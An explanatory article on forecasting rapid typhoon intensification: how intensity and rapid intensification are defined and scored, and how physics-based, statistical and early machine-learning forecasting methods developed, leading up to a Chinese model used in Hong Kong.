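# The Chinese machine-learning model for forecasting rapid typhoon intensification, and its use in Hong Kong

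## Typhoon intensity, rapid intensification and how forecasts of it are scored

In June 2026, *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons*, by Feng in the South China Morning Post, reported that the Hong Kong Observatory and mainland China's National Meteorological Centre had a new machine-learning model in place for forecasting when a typhoon will rapidly intensify. A team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built the model, which forecasts only rapid intensification over the next 12 or 24 hours.

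A typhoon is a strong tropical cyclone, a rotating storm that forms over warm ocean. The US National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms* defines a typhoon as having winds of at least 64 knots (119 kilometres per hour) and uses the term only for storms in the Pacific north of the equator and west of the International Date Line. In the Atlantic, the same kind of storm is called a hurricane.

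Meteorologists measure a storm's intensity by its maximum sustained wind, which is the highest wind near the centre, 10 metres above the surface, averaged over a fixed number of minutes. Averaging smooths out gusts, which can be far stronger. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Gust vs Sustained Wind* (2019) gives the example of a line of thunderstorms that crossed the city on 20 April 2019, when the station at King's Park recorded a gust of 117 km/h in an hour whose highest ten-minute mean was 36 km/h. The Observatory sorts tropical cyclones by their ten-minute winds into six classes, from tropical depression to super typhoon. The top three date from 2009, when it split the old "typhoon" class into typhoon, severe typhoon and super typhoon to make people more alert to the stronger ones.

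Rapid intensification is roughly a rise of 15 metres per second or more in a typhoon's maximum sustained wind within a day. SIAT's *China deploys first 24-hour rapid intensification forecast model for typhoons* (2026) lists Rammasun (2014), Hato (2017) and Yagi (2024) as typhoons that intensified rapidly before landfall and then caused heavy casualties and losses.

### Where the storm goes and how strong it gets

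Forecasters treat a typhoon's path (its track) and its intensity as separate problems, and they have long been better at predicting the track. Typhoon Vicente showed this gap in Hong Kong in 2012, when it grew from a tropical depression into a severe typhoon within two days over the South China Sea. A professor of atmospheric science told the South China Morning Post afterwards that there had been many advances in predicting a typhoon's movement but little progress on changes in its strength.

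Hong Kong's warnings depend on forecasts of both track and intensity, because the wind in the city varies with the storm's distance and strength. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Tropical Cyclone Warning Signal* sets out a numbered scale, in which No. 1 means that a tropical cyclone has come within about 800 kilometres and may affect the territory. No. 3 means sustained winds of 41 to 62 km/h near sea level, No. 8 means 63 to 117 km/h, and No. 10 means 118 km/h or more. No. 9 means that gale or storm force winds are strengthening significantly or will soon do so. For No. 3 and No. 8, the Observatory consults eight reference anemometers spread across the territory. It issues the signal when it observes or expects winds in the relevant range at half or more of them and expects those winds to persist. Because the decision relies partly on forecasts, an error in either track or intensity can lead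 to the wrong signal.

Typhoon Yagi had winds of 245 km/h near its eye but stayed about 330 kilometres from Hong Kong. Leung Wing-mo, a former assistant director of the Observatory, told RTHK (2024) that this distance was basically why the wind in the city was not severe. According to the government's notice *Typhoon Yagi departs* (2024), the No. 8 signal was in force from 6.20 p.m. on 5 September until 12.40 p.m. the next day, when the No. 3 signal replaced it. A radar image in the Hong Kong Observatory's *Super Typhoon Yagi (2411)* shows that the storm was closest at 8 p.m. on 5 September. Nine people sought hospital treatment.

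Super Typhoon Saola, a year earlier, came within 40 kilometres of Hong Kong. *Tropical Cyclone Forecasting and Impact Alerting* (Ho, 2023), a set of training slides by an Observatory scientific officer, lists an hourly mean wind of 154 km/h at Waglan Island, more than 3,000 reports of fallen trees and 460 cancelled flights. The slides also reproduce the Observatory's warning that the storm surge might match that of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018 if Saola passed south of the city, but would be relatively small if it came ashore to the east and passed to the north. The surge also depended on the storm's strength as it passed.

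Mistakes in either direction are expensive. Hong Kong suspended school classes and stock trading for the day during Yagi, as was then the practice, according to the South China Morning Post's *Super Typhoon Yagi*. A No. 10 signal can bring the whole city to a halt for hours, according to the newspaper's *When a typhoon hits Hong Kong* (2025). *AI-Assisted Production of Ocean Surface Winds From Remote Sensing Satellites*, a project description from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, puts the average loss from a No. 8 signal at about HK$3.7 billion for each day of city-wide shutdown.

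Rapid intensification can also leave people little time to change their plans. The National Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, because preparation becomes difficult once those winds arrive. Within that period, a storm can intensify rapidly for a full 24 hours after people have prepared for a weaker one.

### How a typhoon gains strength

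A typhoon gets its energy from the heat of the sea. Chan, in *Why do Tropical Cyclones Require Sea Surface Temperatures of 26°C to Form?*, compares it to an engine fuelled by warm, moist air. That air rises in the thunderstorms of the rainbands and the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the calm eye. As the air rises, it cools and its water vapour condenses, releasing the latent heat that the water took up when it evaporated. This heat makes the storm's core warmer than its surroundings. Warm air is lighter, so the surface pressure falls, air flows in faster, and the stronger wind draws more moisture from the sea.

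For this to start, the water has to be at least about 26°C through a layer some 50 metres deep, because the storm's winds stir up colder water from below. At the top of the storm, heat escapes into the cold upper air, and the temperature difference between bottom and top lets the storm turn heat into wind. Landsea, writing for the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, points out that very little of the heat released goes into lowering the pressure and speeding up the wind, so where the heat ends up matters as well as how much of it there is.

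Vertical wind shear is the change in wind speed or direction with height. Lam and Kong (*How does vertical wind shear affect the development of Tropical Cyclone?*, 2022) explain that strong shear tilts the thunderstorms near a cyclone's centre and carries heat and moisture away from the core. If the strong shear lasts, the circulation near the sea surface can separate from the cloud above it. This happened to Tropical Cyclone Omais on 22 August 2021, and it then gradually weakened.

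Even without wind shear, a storm cannot strengthen indefinitely. A reference entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL describes a limit on intensity that is strongly related to the water temperature along the storm's path. Potential intensity is the calculated value of such a limit, the strongest wind that the storm could sustain given the sea below and the air above. The limit exists because the flow of heat from the sea rises roughly in proportion to the wind speed, while the energy lost to friction rises with its cube, so at some speed the loss matches the supply. For example, if the wind speed doubles, the heat flow roughly doubles but the friction loss increases eightfold.

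A storm far below its potential intensity has room to strengthen, and weak wind shear does little to stop it. *Influence of inner-core symmetry on tropical cyclone rapid intensification and its forecasting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the SIAT model, lists both among the model's key predictors, along with the recent trend in the storm's wind and the symmetry of its inner core. Rapid intensification is hard to forecast in large part because it is rare even though favourable surroundings are common.

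### Yagi, September 2024

Yagi formed east of the Philippines on 1 September 2024, crossed Luzon the next day and entered the northern South China Sea on 3 September, according to the Hong Kong Observatory's *Report on Super Typhoon Yagi (2411)*. *"Rapid Intensification" of Tropical Cyclones* (Wong and Lui, 2025), published on the Observatory's website, uses Yagi's strengthening over the following two days as its example of rapid intensification. At 5 a.m. on 3 September, the cloud was still loosely arranged and the Observatory estimated the maximum sustained wind at 75 km/h. The estimate was 110 km/h a day later and 205 km/h at 5 a.m. on 5 September.

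Yagi's winds rose by 35 km/h on the first of those days, which is fast but ordinary, and by 95 km/h on the second. The second day's rise took it from severe tropical storm to super typhoon, through the two classes in between. For comparison, Wong and Lui cite the standard growth model that the meteorologist Dvorak based on satellite observations. In that model, an average storm takes a day to go from tropical depression to near tropical storm strength, and another day to become a severe tropical storm.

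Wong and Lui attribute Yagi's rapid intensification to very warm water and weak wind shear. Zhan and Feng (2025), in *Causes and predictability of the "explosive" intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi*, found that the sea under the storm was 30 to 31°C, but that shear was moderate the day before the rapid intensification and fell during it. Six hours before the intensification began, the storm was badly tilted. Its centre at a height of about five kilometres lay some 80 kilometres to one side of its centre at the surface. The tilt had shrunk sharply within six hours of the start, and by 12 to 18 hours the two centres were nearly aligned. Over the same period, the radius of strongest wind shrank from about 100 kilometres to about 60. As the storm became upright, heat stayed in its core, the reverse of what happens when shear tilts a storm.

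The storm was hard to forecast even with those conditions taken into account. Zhan and Feng checked a regional system in Shanghai that makes 20 parallel runs of one physics-based model, which computes the atmosphere's evolution from physical equations. None of the runs started 24 or 12 hours before the burst produced the full 24 hours of rapid intensification, but a fifth of those started 48 hours before did. Zhan and Feng suggest that the earlier runs did better because they began with a weak storm, whose strength the system had about right, and had longer to adjust.

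In a 2021 assessment quoted by Wong and Lui, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it likely that rapid intensification had become more common worldwide over the previous four decades. The panel had medium confidence that natural variability alone could not explain the change.

### What counts as rapid

Yagi meets every proposed definition of rapid intensification. Many storms meet some definitions but not others because, as Wong and Lui say, no globally consistent one exists. They offer the Observatory's thresholds, which are lower for the South China Sea than for the wider western North Pacific, as only one reference indicator. Researchers choose their own thresholds. Wang, Yang and Li (2025) use a rise in wind speed of 13 m/s in 24 hours in *Advancing forecasting capabilities*, a paper on another machine-learning method, and Zhan and Feng count any rise of more than 8 m/s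 in 12 hours near the coast.

| Source | Period | Threshold as published | m/s | km/h | knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAT | 24 hours | more than 15 m/s | 15.0 | 54.0 | 29.2 |
| National Hurricane Center | 24 hours | at least 30 knots | 15.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 hours | at least 13 m/s | 13.0 | 46.8 | 25.3 |
| Wong and Lui, western North Pacific | 24 hours | at least 45 km/h | 12.5 | 45.0 | 24.3 |
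| Wong and Lui, South China Sea | 24 hours | at least 40 km/h | 11.1 | 40.0 | 21.6 |
| SIAT | 12 hours | more than 10 m/s | 10.0 | 36.0 | 19.4 |
| Zhan and Feng | 12 hours | more than 8 m/s | 8.0 | 28.8 | 15.6 |

SIAT's 24-hour threshold is nearly the same as the American one, and the others are easier to reach. If the thresholds are taken at face value, a storm whose wind rose by 48 km/h in a day would meet the Observatory's and Wang and colleagues', but not SIAT's or the American one. Hurricane Helene in 2024 was close to the SIAT and American thresholds. Its wind rose from 45 to 80 miles per hour in 24 hours, an increase of 30.4 knots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Rapid Intensification*. Zhan and Feng count three episodes of rapid intensification in Yagi. The second and third, rises of 10 and 8 m/s, would not have met SIAT's 12-hour condition.

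Ho explains that the 30-knot figure comes from the 95th percentile of all intensity changes, which forecasters commonly use as the threshold, so "rapid" means roughly the fastest 5%. The figure applies to the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific and measures the change in one-minute winds over 24 hours. The Observatory's version converts it to ten-minute winds.

Weather agencies average wind speed over different periods. NOAA's *International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS) Technical Documentation* (2025) lists one minute for the United States, two for mainland China and ten for Hong Kong and Japan. The highest one-minute average within a ten-minute period is at least as high as the average for the whole period, and about 12% higher by NOAA's rule of thumb. In *Wind Speed Time Averaging Conversions for Tropical Cyclone Conditions*, draft recommendations for the World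 Meteorological Organization, Harper, Kepert and Ginger (2008) argued that the usual 13% adjustment suits coasts but is much too large over open sea, where they proposed 5%.

These factors convert the American threshold of 55.6 km/h on one-minute winds to between 50 and 53 km/h on ten-minute winds. The Observatory's threshold is lower, at 45 km/h, so averaging time explains at most about half of the gap. The rest probably comes from a different spread of intensity changes in each ocean.

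NOAA warns against relying on any such factor, because agencies also differ in their procedures and in the observations they have, and there is no simple way to convert one agency's winds into another's. Using mainland records, Zhan and Feng put the rise in Yagi's wind during its first burst of intensification at 119 km/h, from 25 to 58 m/s. The Observatory put the rise at 95 km/h, over a somewhat different 24 hours.

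Measurements of intensity are also uncertain. After a storm, each agency reviews all the data and produces a best track, a revised record of the storm's position and intensity, which researchers usually use to score forecasts. Routine flights into storms are mostly limited to the Western Hemisphere, so agencies rely heavily on estimates from satellite images for the western Pacific. NOAA puts the uncertainty of western Pacific intensities since 2000 at about 10 knots either way, based on the judgement of specialists at a workshop. That is a third of the 30-knot threshold for rapid intensification, so the record probably includes some storms as rapid intensifiers that were not and leaves out others that were.

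### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Once forecasters have picked a threshold, both the forecast and the outcome are either yes or no. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization's joint working group on the subject (JWGFVR), gives the standard names for the four combinations. A hit is an event that was forecast, a miss is an event that was not forecast, a false alarm is a forecast event that did not happen, and a correct negative is a forecast of no event when none happened.

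A hypothetical model makes 1,000 forecasts, and rapid intensification occurs in 70 of those cases. The model correctly predicts 35 of the 70 and misses the other 35. It also raises 35 false alarms, which leaves 895 correct negatives. The last column of the table is for a forecaster who never predicts rapid intensification.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented model | Never a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
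| Probability of detection | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 35 ÷ 70 = 50% | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 35 ÷ 70 = 50% | undefined |
| Probability of false detection | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives) | 35 ÷ 930 = 3.8% | 0% |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 35 ÷ 105 = 33% | 0% |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) ÷ all forecasts | 930 ÷ 1,000 = 93% | 93% |

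The model and the forecaster who never predicts rapid intensification have the same accuracy, which is the share of all forecasts that were right. Only the model has skill, but accuracy doesn't show this because correct forecasts for ordinary days make up most of the total. JWGFVR warns of this problem for all rare weather, and the warning applies to any headline claim that a rapid intensification model is "93% accurate". The critical success index avoids the problem by leaving out the correct negatives.

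Probability of detection is the share of real events that the model caught, and the false alarm ratio is the share of its yes forecasts that proved wrong. Neither means much alone. Suppose the model's builders adjust it to forecast yes more often, and it catches 50 events but raises 100 false alarms. Detection improves to 71%, while the false alarm ratio worsens to 67%, the critical success index falls to 29% and accuracy falls to 88%. Whether the adjusted model is better depends on how much harm a missed event does. JWGFVR accepts deliberate over-forecasting of a rare event if a miss would be harmful enough, and a forecaster in Hong Kong with a storm a day away might well prefer the adjusted model.

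The false alarm ratio also depends on how common the event is. If the original model kept its 50% detection rate and 3.8% false detection rate, but only 20 in 1,000 occasions were events, it would have 10 hits and about 37 false alarms, and its false alarm ratio would rise from 50% to 79%. A comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested on the same storms with the same threshold.

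The names are also easy to confuse. The probability of false detection, which is the share of non-events for which the model wrongly forecast an event, is also called the "false alarm rate". Zhang and colleagues, like many news reports, use "false alarm rate" (FAR) to mean the false alarm ratio. In the invented example, the probability of false detection is 3.8% and the false alarm ratio is 50%.

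The remaining problem is that scores are often based on few events. JWGFVR advises putting error bounds on scores, especially for rare events. With 70 independent events, a detection rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. But the events are seldom independent. Best tracks have an entry every six hours, so 24-hour periods that start six hours apart overlap, and a single storm like Yagi can supply several of the 70.

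## Forecasting rapid intensification before 2023: physics-based models, statistics and early machine learning

Forecasts of a storm's track improved for decades before forecasts of its intensity did. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center*, write that the US centre's track errors have fallen dramatically since the 1970s, while its intensity errors stayed roughly level into the early 2000s and then began to shrink. The Journal of Integration Technology's *李晴岚研究员团队在西北太平洋热带气旋强度预报研究取得进展* (2019), a note on intensity research at SIAT, attributes 30 years of better track forecasts to weather satellites and ensemble forecasting, in which forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points. It reports that intensity forecasting made very little progress over the same period.

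### Why physics-based models fell short

The winds that carry a typhoon extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so a physics-based model can represent them even on a coarse grid. Intensity also depends on the inner core, which is far smaller. A model holds one value each for wind, temperature and humidity in every grid box. When Yagi's strongest winds were about 60 kilometres from its centre, a grid with 25-kilometre boxes would have had two or three boxes between the centre and those winds, and a 3-kilometre grid would have had 20. But halving the grid spacing makes the computation about eight times as large, because there are four times as many boxes and the time steps usually have to be half as long.

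The main US global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), had a grid too coarse to resolve a storm's inner core until very recently. DeMaria and colleagues found that it did not correctly forecast any case of rapid intensification in the Atlantic before 2016.

Some processes, such as turbulence just above the waves, are too small for any practical grid, so modellers use formulas to estimate their average effect in each grid box. Coarser grids require such formulas for whole thunderstorms too. The formulas control how much heat and moisture the storm takes from the sea and where the heat ends up, so small errors in them can change the forecast intensity a lot. A US hurricane model built at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in the early 1990s had a fairly coarse grid, approximated its thunderstorms and had no ocean model to simulate the cooling of the water beneath the storm.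 About 90% of its Atlantic forecasts of rapid intensification were false alarms, and DeMaria and colleagues think those three simplifications were probably part of the reason.

A model also needs an accurate picture of the storm at the start, which is hard to get in the western Pacific, where few aircraft fly into storms. *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting* (Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues, 2025) lists the growth of errors in the starting conditions, incomplete physics and limits in the methods for feeding observations into models among the reasons rapid changes remain hard to predict.

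Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Forecasting Capability of CMA-TRAMS Model for Rapid Intensification*, examined two models' forecasts of Typhoon Lekima in 2019. CMA-TRAMS is the China Meteorological Administration's regional model for the South China Sea, and HRES is the high-resolution global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Both models forecast that Lekima would strengthen, but clearly more slowly than it did. Both forecasts met the standard for rapid intensification over 6 hours, but neither met it over 12 or 24 hours.

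Huang and colleagues then reran CMA-TRAMS with different settings. A 3-kilometre grid gave a better track and intensity than a 9-kilometre one, but did not improve the forecast of rapid intensification. Placing a 3-kilometre grid inside a 9-kilometre one improved it markedly, as did combining a new formula for sea temperature with starting data that had more vertical detail. The formula widened the temperature difference between sea and air, so more heat and moisture flowed into the inner core and the pressure there fell faster. These results show that a finer grid is not enough if the model gets the heat supply wrong, but they come from one storm, and settings that suit Lekima might make another storm strengthen too much.

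### SHIPS and the trouble with averages

Statistical schemes use past storms to estimate what usually happens to a storm in a given situation, without simulating its inner core. The best known is the US Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS), which the National Hurricane Center has had since 1991. *An Updated Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS)* (DeMaria and Kaplan, 1999) describes it as a multiple regression, a formula that multiplies each predictor by a fixed weight and adds the results. The predictors cover climatology (what storms usually do at that place and time of year), persistence (what this storm has been doing) and the surrounding weather. SHIPS is called a statistical-dynamical scheme because it takes its forecast of the surrounding weather from a physics-based model, the GFS.

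In its first years, SHIPS did not forecast any rapid intensification in the Atlantic, partly because regression predicts the average outcome. Suppose ten past storms had equally favourable conditions, and three gained 35 knots in a day while seven gained 10. The average gain is 17.5 knots, so a regression would forecast about that for the next storm in similar conditions. That is far below the 30-knot threshold, even though the storm has a 30% chance of intensifying rapidly.

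The developers therefore built a separate tool, the SHIPS rapid intensification index, which treats rapid intensification as a yes-or-no event and estimates its probability. Forecasters began receiving it in 2001 for Atlantic storms and in 2005 for eastern North Pacific storms. The original index had five predictors, each with a cut-off equal to its average value in past cases of rapid intensification. It counted how many cut-offs the current storm met, and its estimate was the share of past storms with the same count that had intensified rapidly. The index did not take into account how far a storm exceeded each cut-off.

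### From eight predictors to a probability

*A Revised Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Index* (Kaplan, DeMaria and Knaff, 2010) describes the version that replaced it. The Atlantic index used eight predictors. The table gives their averages in the cases from 1995 to 2006 used to build the index for a 30-knot rise in 24 hours.

| Predictor | Rapid intensification (155 cases) | No rapid intensification (1,506 cases) |
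|---|---|---|
| Wind change over the previous 12 hours | +4.3 m/s | +1.5 m/s |
| Vertical wind shear | 5.1 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| Outward spread of air at the storm's top (divergence) | 49.2 × 10⁻⁷ per second | 25.6 × 10⁻⁷ per second |
| Relative humidity in the lower atmosphere | 73.5% | 69.1% |
| Gap between current and potential intensity | 39.7 m/s | 37.3 m/s |
| Heat content of the upper ocean | 55.3 kJ/cm² | 39.0 kJ/cm² |
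| Share of the area 50 to 200 km from the centre with cloud tops at −30°C or colder | 79.5% | 57.6% |
| Unevenness of cloud-top temperature in that area (standard deviation) | 12.5°C | 17.1°C |

All of the differences are in the direction expected from storm physics, but the two groups overlap heavily. Storms intensified rapidly in shear as strong as 12.3 m/s, well above the average for storms that did not intensify rapidly. No single predictor can separate the groups, so the index combines the predictors.

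The index first scores every predictor from 0 (least favourable) to 1 (most favourable). Shear in the rapid intensification cases ranged from 1.5 to 12.3 m/s, so shear of 1.5 m/s or less scores 1, 12.3 m/s or more scores 0, and the midpoint, 6.9 m/s, scores 0.5. If any predictor scores 0, the index sets the probability of rapid intensification to zero.

The next step is linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the weights that best separate two groups. It chooses them so that the weighted totals of the two groups lie as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. The total for a storm is

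R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈,

where each s is a scaled predictor and each w is its weight. With only two predictors, weights of 2 and 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the total would be 2.1.

To turn the total into a probability, Kaplan and colleagues sorted the past cases by their totals and divided them into four bins, each with the same number of rapid intensification cases. The probability for a bin is the share of its cases that intensified rapidly. For example, if each bin holds 40 such cases, the probability is 4% for the lowest bin if it also holds 960 other cases, and 40% for the highest bin if it holds 60 others. A new storm's probability is interpolated between those of the bins.

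In the Atlantic, the wind change over the previous 12 hours, the divergence and the shear had the largest weights, and the evenness of the cloud had much more weight than its amount. In the eastern North Pacific, where shear is usually weak, the largest weights were for the recent wind change, the evenness of the cloud and the gap between current and potential intensity. Zhang and colleagues later made inner-core symmetry central to the SIAT model.

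Kaplan and colleagues tested the index on the 2006 and 2007 seasons after building it from earlier years only. They counted any probability above a cut-off as a forecast of rapid intensification. For the 30-knot threshold, the cut-off was about 20% in the Atlantic and just over 30% in the eastern North Pacific. Across thresholds of 25, 30 and 35 knots, the index detected 15 to 59% of cases in the Atlantic, and 71 to 85% of its warnings were false alarms. In the eastern North Pacific it detected 53 to 73% of cases, and 53 to 79% of its warnings were false alarms. It detected more cases than the other guidance available at the time. A high share of false alarms is expected with a 20% cut-off, because a storm just above it has about a four-in-five chance of not intensifying rapidly.

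### Logistic and Bayesian versions

In 2016, the National Hurricane Center added two more versions of the index, one based on logistic regression and one on Bayesian statistics. Logistic regression also starts with a weighted sum, but passes it through an S-shaped curve that always gives a value between 0 and 1:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. This makes sorting into bins unnecessary. A Bayesian method starts from the overall frequency of rapid intensification, then raises or lowers it according to how much more or less common the storm's conditions were in past cases with rapid intensification than in those without it.

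The new versions used different predictors and made different errors. DeMaria and colleagues compared each version's average forecast probability with the frequency of rapid intensification in the Atlantic from 2016 to 2020. The discriminant version was 28% too high, the logistic version 7% too low and the Bayesian version 60% too low. The plain average of all three was 13% too low, but it was the most skilful forecast there.

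DeMaria and colleagues measured skill with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Since 2016, the index has improved on always forecasting the long-term average by 15 to 20% in the Atlantic, and by 20 to 25% in the eastern North Pacific in the latest five-year period. Bai, Chen and Lin (2019), in *Benchmarking Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification with Satellite Images and Attention-based Deep Models*, object that the Brier score has the same weakness as accuracy when events are rare. If one case in 20 is an event, always forecasting 0% gets a nearly perfect score of about 0.05. Comparing the score with a baseline, as DeMaria and colleagues do, removes much of this problem.

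DTOPS, introduced in 2018, applies logistic regression to the intensity forecasts of five other models, together with the storm's current strength and latitude. Over its first three seasons, it had the best score for four of eight definitions of rapid intensification in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern North Pacific. If a model tends to forecast a 20-knot rise before storms that then gain 35 knots, its own forecasts miss the rapid intensification, but DTOPS can give a higher probability of rapid intensification when that model forecasts 20 knots.

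### How often US forecasts caught it

DeMaria and colleagues also checked the guidance that forecasts a specific wind speed. They call a model useful if it correctly forecasts at least some cases of rapid intensification and no more than half of its rapid intensification forecasts are false alarms. No model met that standard in the Atlantic between 1991 and about 2015. The table shows the results for 2016 to 2020, using a rapid intensification threshold of a 30-knot increase in wind speed in 24 hours.

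| Guidance | Type | Atlantic: detected | Atlantic: false alarm ratio | Eastern North Pacific: detected | Eastern North Pacific: false alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIPS | statistical-dynamical | 3% | 33% | 18% | 34% |
| LGEM | statistical-dynamical | 4% | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| HWRF | regional physics-based | 10% | 50% | 13% | 48% |
| HMON | regional physics-based | 21% | 50% | 16% | 51% |
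| GFS | global physics-based | 1% | 0% | 7% | 45% |
| IVCN | equal-weight average of models | 3% | 0% | 7% | 30% |
| HCCA | weighted average of models | 9% | 21% | 31% | 43% |
| Official forecast | human forecasters using all guidance | 14% | 32% | 35% | 31% |

The Atlantic had about 124 cases in those five years, so the official forecasts caught about 17 and missed more than 100, with about 8 false alarms. The GFS and IVCN had no false alarms, but they also made very few forecasts of rapid intensification. A detection rate of 1% means about one correct forecast, and 3% means about four.

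The regional physics-based models did best in the Atlantic, while the statistical schemes and HCCA were better in the eastern North Pacific, where rapid intensification is more common. Equal-weight averages such as IVCN did badly because averaging shrinks a large rise in intensity that only one model forecasts. HCCA weights its members by their past performance and caught about four times as many eastern North Pacific cases as IVCN.

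Poor guidance may also have discouraged forecasters from predicting rapid intensification. In the late 1980s, when they had almost no intensity models, they forecast it in the Atlantic about a fifth as often as it occurred, and two-thirds of those forecasts were wrong. After SHIPS and the GFDL model arrived, they forecast it less than a tenth as often as it occurred, and this lasted until 2000. DeMaria and colleagues suggest that forecasters became more reluctant because SHIPS never forecast rapid intensification and the GFDL model was nearly always wrong about it, though they note that earlier deadlines and different storms may also have contributed.

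Forecasts showed signs of progress by 2020. In cases where a storm intensified rapidly or a model forecast that it would, IVCN's average 24-hour error fell from 26 knots in 2015–2017 to 19 knots in 2018–2020. Its error over all forecasts was about 10 knots. Moskaitis, Doyle and Stern (2024), in *The Performance of Operational Regional Dynamical Model Forecasts*, reported that regional models had come to forecast rapid intensification about as often as it happens. They cited Hurricane Otis in 2023 as a reminder that the models still miss some cases.

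### The western North Pacific and Li Qinglan's regression scheme

None of these US scores covers typhoons. The SHIPS index applied only to the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and its weights differed even between those two, so they could not simply be reused in another ocean. For typhoons, the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center had a scheme called STIPS, which was the counterpart of the SHIPS intensity model rather than of the index. Knaff, Sampson and DeMaria (2005), in *An Operational Statistical Typhoon Intensity Prediction Scheme for the Western North Pacific*, describe it as a multiple linear regression that forecast intensity at 12-hour intervals out to five days.

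*An operational rapid intensification prediction aid (RIPA)* describes a later counterpart of the index, a tool for the western North Pacific that averages the results of a linear discriminant analysis and a logistic regression. Its developers fitted the formulas to the conditions that past storms met, but in use the tool relies on forecast conditions, so errors in the weather forecast also make its probabilities less accurate.

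In China, Li Qinglan's team at SIAT published a regression scheme in *Statistical Regression Scheme for Intensity Prediction of Tropical Cyclones* (2018). It forecasts the change in a typhoon's intensity over the next 12 to 72 hours, in 12-hour steps. The team used best tracks from 2000 to 2015 from the Shanghai Typhoon Institute and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, fitted the formulas to the years up to 2011 and tested them on the remaining four. Over the sea, the most important predictors were the change in wind during the previous 12 hours, the gap between current and potential intensity, and the wind shear 200 to 800 kilometres from the centre. These closely match the predictors that mattered in the US.

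The new element was the sea-land ratio, which measures how much of a storm's surroundings is water. A typhoon near the coast loses part of its heat supply before its centre reaches land, and most earlier work had concentrated on the open ocean. In a later paper, *Tropical Cyclones Intensity Prediction in the Western North Pacific* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the same team measured the ratio within 500 kilometres of the centre. They counted a storm as over open ocean if the ratio was above 0.99, near the coast between 0.5 and 0.99, and over land below 0.5. The ratio must therefore be the sea's share of the whole circle, because sea area divided by land area would have no upper limit.

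A typhoon 500 kilometres off an idealised straight coastline has a ratio of 1. At 250 kilometres, land covers about 20% of the circle and the ratio is 0.80. The ratio falls to 0.50 when the centre crosses the coast and to about 0.37 when the centre is 100 kilometres inland. Adding the ratio improved the forecasts for storms near the coast and over land, which matter most to a city like Hong Kong.

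The scheme was still a regression, so it had the same problem with averages as SHIPS. It was also linear, so an extra degree of sea temperature added the same amount to the forecast whether the shear was weak or strong. Zhu and colleagues, who included forecasters at mainland China's National Meteorological Centre, replaced it with gradient-boosted trees. This machine-learning method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and can learn that one condition matters only when another is present. On the same training and test years, the new method reduced the average error by 26% with the Shanghai data and 11% with the American data.

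Most of that gain came on days without rapid intensification. Zhu and colleagues ran the new model on Typhoons Soudelor (2015) and Mangkhut (2018). Its 12- and 24-hour forecasts followed the general rise and fall of the wind, but the researchers judged its performance unsatisfactory during rapid intensification, the problem that had led the Americans to build a separate index.

### The first machine-learning gains

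Researchers had by then already applied machine learning to the yes-or-no question of whether a storm would intensify rapidly. *Improvements in typhoon intensity change classification* (2016) used decision trees to classify typhoons and tested a measure of potential intensity that accounts for the cooling of the sea under the storm. The tree with this measure caught many more cases of rapid intensification, with fewer false alarms, than a tree based on sea surface temperature alone. The ordinary measure of potential intensity overestimated how strong many storms could become, especially those that did not intensify rapidly.

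Bai and colleagues trained a neural network on satellite images of tropical cyclones rather than on a few averages for each storm, because where and when something happens inside a storm can determine whether it intensifies. They released the images, which covered storms from around the world, and kept the storms of 2015 to 2017 aside for testing. They had to keep the network small because the data included only about 1,900 storms in 15 years, with rapid intensification in about one period in 20.

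In *Applying Satellite Observations of Tropical Cyclone Internal Structures to Rapid Intensification Forecast* (2020), Su and colleagues added satellite measurements of inner-core rain to the predictors of the US index. They had found that each level of intensity has an amount of inner-core rain at which storms tend to hold steady. The further a storm's rain was above that amount, the more it tended to strengthen over the next 24 hours. This fits the physics, since more rain means more heat released in the core.

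For Atlantic storms from 2009 to 2014, their model's probability of detection was 40% higher than the operational index's at the 25-knot threshold, 60% higher at 30 knots and 200% higher at 35 knots. The false alarm ratio rose by only 4 to 7%. These are relative changes, so a 200% gain would raise a detection rate of 10% to 30%. The index was also a weak baseline in those years. DeMaria and colleagues found that it generally had no skill in the Atlantic from 2011 to 2015, when rapid intensification was unusually rare, and its major upgrade came only in 2016.

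*The Development of a Consensus Machine Learning Model* (2023) combined several standard machine-learning methods and took its predictors from the output of HWRF, the regional hurricane model in the table above. The most useful predictors described the storm's inner core, above all its relative humidity. Because rapid intensification is rare, the developers added artificial cases of it, each created between similar real ones, and removed ordinary cases that closely resembled it. This raised the probability of detection by about 10%. The finished model detected 56% of cases with a false alarm ratio of 46%, while the operational models detected 10 to 30% with false alarm ratios of 50 to 60%.

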